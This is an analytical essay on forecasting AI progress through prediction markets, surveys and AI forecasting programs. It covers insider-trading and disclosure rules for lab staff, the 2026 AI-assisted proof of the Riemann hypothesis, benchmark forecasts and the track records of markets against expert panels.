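A ban on insider betting deters people best when the potential winnings are small. If losing her job would cost an engineer $500,000, a 3.2% chance of dismissal cancels out a gain of $16,000. The ban is less effective when a friend can place the bet for her.

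Letting insiders trade on condition that they disclose it works only if the disclosure comes after the trade. A dealer who knows that an OpenAI launch manager wants to buy will ask for nearly a dollar, so the manager has no reason to buy. In the United States, senior executives of listed companies must report trades in their company's shares within two business days, and a similar rule could apply to prediction markets. Once exchanges know where traders work, they could also publish the day's net purchases by staff of the company concerned, without names. Outsiders would then know how seriously to take a five-cent rise. But by then the employees would already have profited at other traders' expense, and the published figures would make the company's secret even more obvious than the price alone had.

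A fixed delay on trades would keep laboratory staff from profiting from short-lived secrets while still letting them trade on longer-lasting knowledge. Suppose staff may trade, with their employer's permission, only through orders that they cannot cancel and that the exchange carries out 30 days later. An engineer who knows about next week's launch would gain nothing, but one who has concluded from two years of internal results that AI research will be automated sooner than the public thinks could still profit, because her conclusion will usually still be private a month later. She also could not time a purchase around an announcement. For questions about the 2030s, this seems better than a complete ban, though no large exchange works this way and employers might refuse permission.

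Required disclosure makes trading unnecessary when the private fact is a number. A laboratory knows its best internal score on a test and can publish it far more easily than traders can infer it from prices. Under the California law that covers incident reports, developers must already publish information about a new advanced model when they release it. This disclosure comes too late to help anyone forecast the release, and it leaves out models that companies keep for their own use.

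A rule could instead require laboratories to report each quarter's best internal score on a fixed list of tests, three months after the quarter ends. An exchange could list contracts on those scores, which would let people trade on the performance of unreleased models and narrow the measurement gap described earlier. Staff who see the scores early would have to not trade, but outside researchers could compete to forecast them.

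Such a rule should ask for figures, not descriptions. In August, Anthropic said publicly that its speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. This was true of its private estimate, but it would have been equally true of an estimate of 1.2.

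## How questions about AI have fared

Secrecy explains only some of the errors in forecasts about AI. Outsiders also misjudge public evidence, and the largest recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, including two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, obtained a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 16 November. He posted it on 20 November as a four-page letter and 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Lean's users soon verified the code.

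The Metaculus forecast for a solution was in the 2040s in July and still about 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz calls it slightly unfair to treat these dates as live predictions, because many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. If 60 of 100 forecasters wrote 2045 in the spring and never came back, the median would still be 2045 even if the other 40 now said 2028. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Mowshowitz guesses that an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026.

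The five conditions for private knowledge to reach a price help to separate what went wrong.

Someone did know the answer before it was public, but only for four days. Even if every Anthropic employee had been free to trade, the price could not have reflected the proof before 16 November. Much of the best evidence before then was public. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October. Laboratory staff presumably knew better than outsiders how good the unreleased models were at mathematics, and that knowledge might have moved the July forecast, though nobody had a proof then.

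People with inside information could not properly trade on it. Kalshi's contract on the next Millennium Prize, which covers the Riemann hypothesis among other problems, bars anyone with "material, non-public information" about the outcome, according to the rules on Solflare. On Metaculus, an Anthropic employee with such information who changed her forecast to 2026 would have been leaking a secret to improve her score.

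The rewards were small for everyone else too. A Metaculus user who had forecast 2045 gained little by returning in October to read about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Kalshi's contract offered money, but not much. Octagon AI (2026), which publishes automated reports on markets, counted 5,537 contracts traded by late February. An outsider who bought 1,000 "before 2030" contracts at the June price of 38 cents would have had an expected profit of $420 if the true chance of an award by then was 80%.

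The payoff also depended only loosely on the mathematics. Under Clay's two-year rule, someone who knew about the proof could use that knowledge only by betting on the later dates, and those bets also depended on the decisions of a journal's referees and Clay's committee.

Finally, the price would have been hard for other people to interpret. Over nine days in February, Kalshi's "before 2028" price fell from 20 to 12 cents, rose as high as 40 and fell back to 16. "Before 2035" went from 49 to 74 cents in a day and was back at 58 two days later. Both prices moved this much although nobody had solved a Millennium problem, so a reader could have inferred very little from a ten-cent rise in November.

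Every condition was weak, but the most damaging failure was probably the lack of a reward for studying public evidence. A well-funded contract on a Lean proof, opened in October, would have paid people to ask how far the quasi-Riemann proofs were from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some might still have said ten years. When traders did put money in, they were following the news, as when Kalshi's P versus NP prices jumped after the announcement. Asterisk describes the same pattern in contracts on wars and other risks. A story must already be large to attract enough traders for a useful probability, so the markets monitor known risks but do not detect new ones.

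Claude did no better in an exchange shared by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, where it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people seldom ask about a 40-day window for a 167-year-old problem without a reason. Traders have to make the same inference when a stranger starts buying. Under Hanson's rule with *b* = $10,000, a trader who moved the price from 1% to 0.05% would have gained less than $100 if no proof appeared and lost about $30,000 if one did.

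### Three prices for the Millennium problems

Several sites had asked about the Millennium problems before the proof, and their probabilities for the period before 2030 are surprisingly close:

| Site | What must happen before 2030 | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | An AI working alone solves a problem and a journal publishes the result | 39%, later 28% | 14 forecasters, later 16 |
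| Manifold | An AI solves a problem | 31% | 173 traders |
| Kalshi | Clay awards a prize to anyone | 33% in February 2026, 38% in June | 5,537 contracts by February |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and the second from Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*

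These are quite different events. Kalshi's contract counts proofs by people, but a journal would have to publish the proof by the end of 2027 to leave time for Clay's process. The Metaculus question allows two more years and rules out any human help. If forecasters had taken the wording seriously, the two forecasts would probably have differed by more than ten points. Many forecasters seem to have been predicting "a big result in mathematics this decade", although the figures come from different dates and the agreement may be partly luck.

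The Metaculus figures also illustrate how unsteady a small crowd's forecast is. The median date moved from December 2033 to July 2036 while the number of forecasters grew from 14 to 16.

The wording matters now that the proof exists. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts with Claude, so a proof of this kind would not count as "operating independently". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked a panel about AI solving "or substantially assist[ing] in solving" a Millennium problem, which fits what happened much better. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* offered separate answers for who would do the work. Its 16 traders gave 20% to people and AI together, 3% to AI alone, 1.7% to people alone and 75% to no proof. They correctly ranked people and AI together as the most likely route, but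 thought a proof by 2028 unlikely.

A price can also turn out right for the wrong reason. On Manifold, 38 traders gave OpenAI a 3% chance of publishing the first proof before 2027. The Anthropic employee was first, so the low price looks accurate. But most of the other 97% was presumably a bet that nobody would have a proof so soon.

### Benchmarks and olympiad gold

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran an early test of AI forecasts in 2021. He had forecasters on the site Hypermind predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the following years, with prizes for accuracy. For June 2022, they expected a best score of about 13% on MATH, a set of math competition problems, but in the last days of that month Google published a model that scored 50%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they expected about 57%, but the best model reached 68%. Image classifiers, however, improved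 more slowly than expected at resisting deliberately altered pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 people answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to settle. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

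| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The product of the four probabilities in each column is about 65 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so someone who got that right would do well on every one. This gap would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the questions were independent, but because they were not, the evidence is closer to one surprise than to four.

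Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The median of all the forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. But individuals did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Still, a sponsor could sensibly open an AI contract at the price a trend line implies, so that traders earn money only for improving on it.

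Participants' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The most accurate participants did not share a view about the long run that readers could adopt, so short-term contracts may be a poor way to pick experts for long-term questions.

Market prices for an AI winning olympiad gold rose substantially between 2022 and 2025. Before the 2025 contest, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* stood at 44%, with 294 traders. Its creator accepted ordinary prose proofs as well as formal ones if the AI worked within the human time limit. The tournament participants had made their forecasts three years earlier, so the difference may reflect the news since then more than any advantage of markets over polls.

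The final result also doesn't show which forecasters were right, because their questions were worded differently. The tournament counted the July 2025 results as gold-level, but Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) settled as "no" because the models were private. Polymarket's real-money contract on gold ended with "yes" almost worthless. A study that scores prices against settlements would rate its last traders as highly accurate, though they were forecasting a prize committee's decision rather than AI performance. AI contracts can be well calibrated even when what they measure differs widely from AI progress, so good calibration is little evidence that prices track that progress.

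### Which way the errors ran

Most of the wrong forecasts about capabilities predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasters underestimated progress on language models in 2021 and 2022, on olympiad mathematics in 2022 and on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Forecast dates for distant milestones have also mostly moved earlier. In 2020, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in about half a century, and by 2025 their median forecast was the early 2030s.

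Experts on AI have made similar revisions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. The paper counts such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and notes that the respondents do not have "any unusual skill at forecasting in general".

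If forecasters weigh evidence properly, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that they adjust too little each time, but doesn't prove it, because AI could have surprised even careful forecasters several years in a row, and the surprises are related to one another.

The order in which questions settle also biases the record. If forecasters in 2022 had reasonably given ten milestones median dates of 2035, only the milestones that arrived early could have settled by 2026. A review that year would find that every settled forecast had been too late. This problem affects questions such as "when will an AI win gold?" and the Riemann question. Questions with a fixed date, such as the best MATH score in June 2022, avoid it, so underestimates on those questions are more convincing evidence that forecasters expected too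 little progress.

Forecast errors are less uniform outside capabilities. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the plants removed only 0.01 million. Companies also delay or cancel launches, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Correcting AI prices toward "sooner" would have improved forecasts of test scores, but these examples suggest it could worsen forecasts of product launches, factory construction or adoption.

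### Asking the same people again

A survey can avoid the stale forecasts that spoiled the Metaculus date, because everyone answers at the same time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technology specialists and members of the public. The wave that asked about the Millennium problems, in August and September 2025, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, in which the panel returned for the first time to a question from the first wave, a year earlier.

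Asking the same people repeatedly is very useful for questions about timelines. If a panel's median moves from 2040 to 2035 and the same people answered both times, some of them must have changed their minds. A market price can also move because different people are trading in June than in January.

But respondents have little reason to spend a week on research, and a monthly panel cannot react to a result on 6 October until its next wave. These drawbacks seem smaller than the cost of locking up traders' money for a question that runs for a decade, but a market is clearly the better choice for a question about next week.

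### The LiveBench price and the panel

In late August, Anthropic was trading at nearly 60 cents in Kalshi's contract on LiveBench's coding ranking, while the panel of eight put its chance at 35%. Tying up money for four months cannot explain the 25-point gap, because at 5% a year it adds less than 2 cents to the range of prices that traders would leave uncorrected.

It is unclear whether the panel consisted of people or AI models. SUN MEDIA calls it an "AI jury" of eight experts and explains the term as a group of specialists from different fields who assess a question about AI, which suggests people. But the article names no members and draws on foreign reports, so the original "AI panel" may have been eight language models. The difference matters because models tend to make the same mistakes. Seven of the eight members picked the same factor as most likely to change the ranking, which was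 that OpenAI had not yet released a version of GPT-5.6 under its "Codex" brand. Eight similar models might agree that closely, but so might eight specialists who had talked to one another.

The panel could be right that traders gave too much weight to Anthropic's two-point lead, but the traders could also have known more about what each company planned to release by December. If the panel was right, anyone could have bought "no" on Anthropic for about 40 cents and received 65 cents on average, so either few people believed the panel or few people with money to bet had heard of its forecast.

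The contract is still open, and its settlement will not establish whether the price or the panel is the better forecaster. For someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely to be better, a win for Anthropic should raise her confidence in the price from 50% to 63%, and a loss should raise her confidence in the panel to 62%. She would need around 23 independent questions with disagreements this large before she could expect to be 95% sure which was better. If the two forecasts were 50% and 55% on each question, she would need nearly 600.

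### People against programs

The longest comparison of AI forecasters with skilled people comes from Metaculus, which enters programs and a team of professional forecasters in the same tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the programs' scores relative to the professionals, where a negative number means that the programs did worse:

| Quarter | Programs' relative score | 95% confidence interval |
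|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The language models behind the programs improved during that year, but the gap did not close. The intervals overlap too much to say that it widened.

The professionals beat the programs again in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval spring results* describes a team of ten who answered 99 of the tournament's 297 questions and were compared with the ten programs that had done best on the other questions. The questions covered 17 categories, from elections to space, and included whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026, which settled as "yes". If the 99 were spread evenly across the categories, about six were on AI, so the result is good evidence about forecasting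 in general but very little evidence about AI questions.

Some papers have reported that language models match or beat superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions these results because the models were tested on questions that had already settled, and information about the answer can leak into such tests. For example, a model that reads a web page edited after the event may look like an excellent forecaster. Tests on open questions avoid this problem, but they take months, and newer models are available by the time they finish. According to Asterisk, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested in October 2025 that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026. The spring results came too early to confirm or refute this.

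### What a few dozen contracts can show

Studies of prediction markets draw on thousands or millions of trades, but very little of that evidence concerns AI. Of the markets Asterisk judged potentially useful, 5,703 had settled, but only dozens of markets track AI. Real-money exchanges also shared too few questions with Manifold or Metaculus to compare their accuracy, so nobody has shown that Kalshi's or Polymarket's prices are better than the alternatives.

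General findings are a weak substitute, since calibration varies by subject and accuracy with the time left to settlement.

Suppose 36 independent AI contracts had all traded at 50 cents a month before they settled. Even if the prices were perfect, anywhere from 12 to 24 of them could easily pay out. Seeing 24 successes, or 67%, would not distinguish a bias towards pessimism about AI from luck.

Real AI contracts are far from independent. Nine contracts about which company will lead a ranking all settle on one result. Five contracts with different deadlines for the release of one model depend on one decision by its maker. A surprise like the Riemann proof can affect the price of every contract on AI and mathematics at once, so if all of them were priced too low in a given year, traders may have made only one mistake.

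The monthly contracts on the best AI model seem to be the quickest way to build up a record, since a new set settles every month, but a year of results could still leave it unclear whether the prices were accurate. In June 2026, Struct showed Anthropic at 89 cents to lead the Arena ranking at the end of the month, with $1.85 million traded. Suppose the favourite stood at 89 cents every month for a year. The probability that it would win all 12 times would be 25% if those prices were exactly right, and 54% if its true chance were 95% each month. Twelve wins would therefore do little to distinguish accurate prices from prices that were six cents too low.

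Even a perfect score over several years would mostly show that the leader in the middle of a month usually leads at the end of it, which the tournament's no-change formula would also have predicted. The questions on which prices could add information, such as when a leader will fall behind or when a hard problem will be solved, come up a few times a year at most, and many of them will not resolve until the 2030s.
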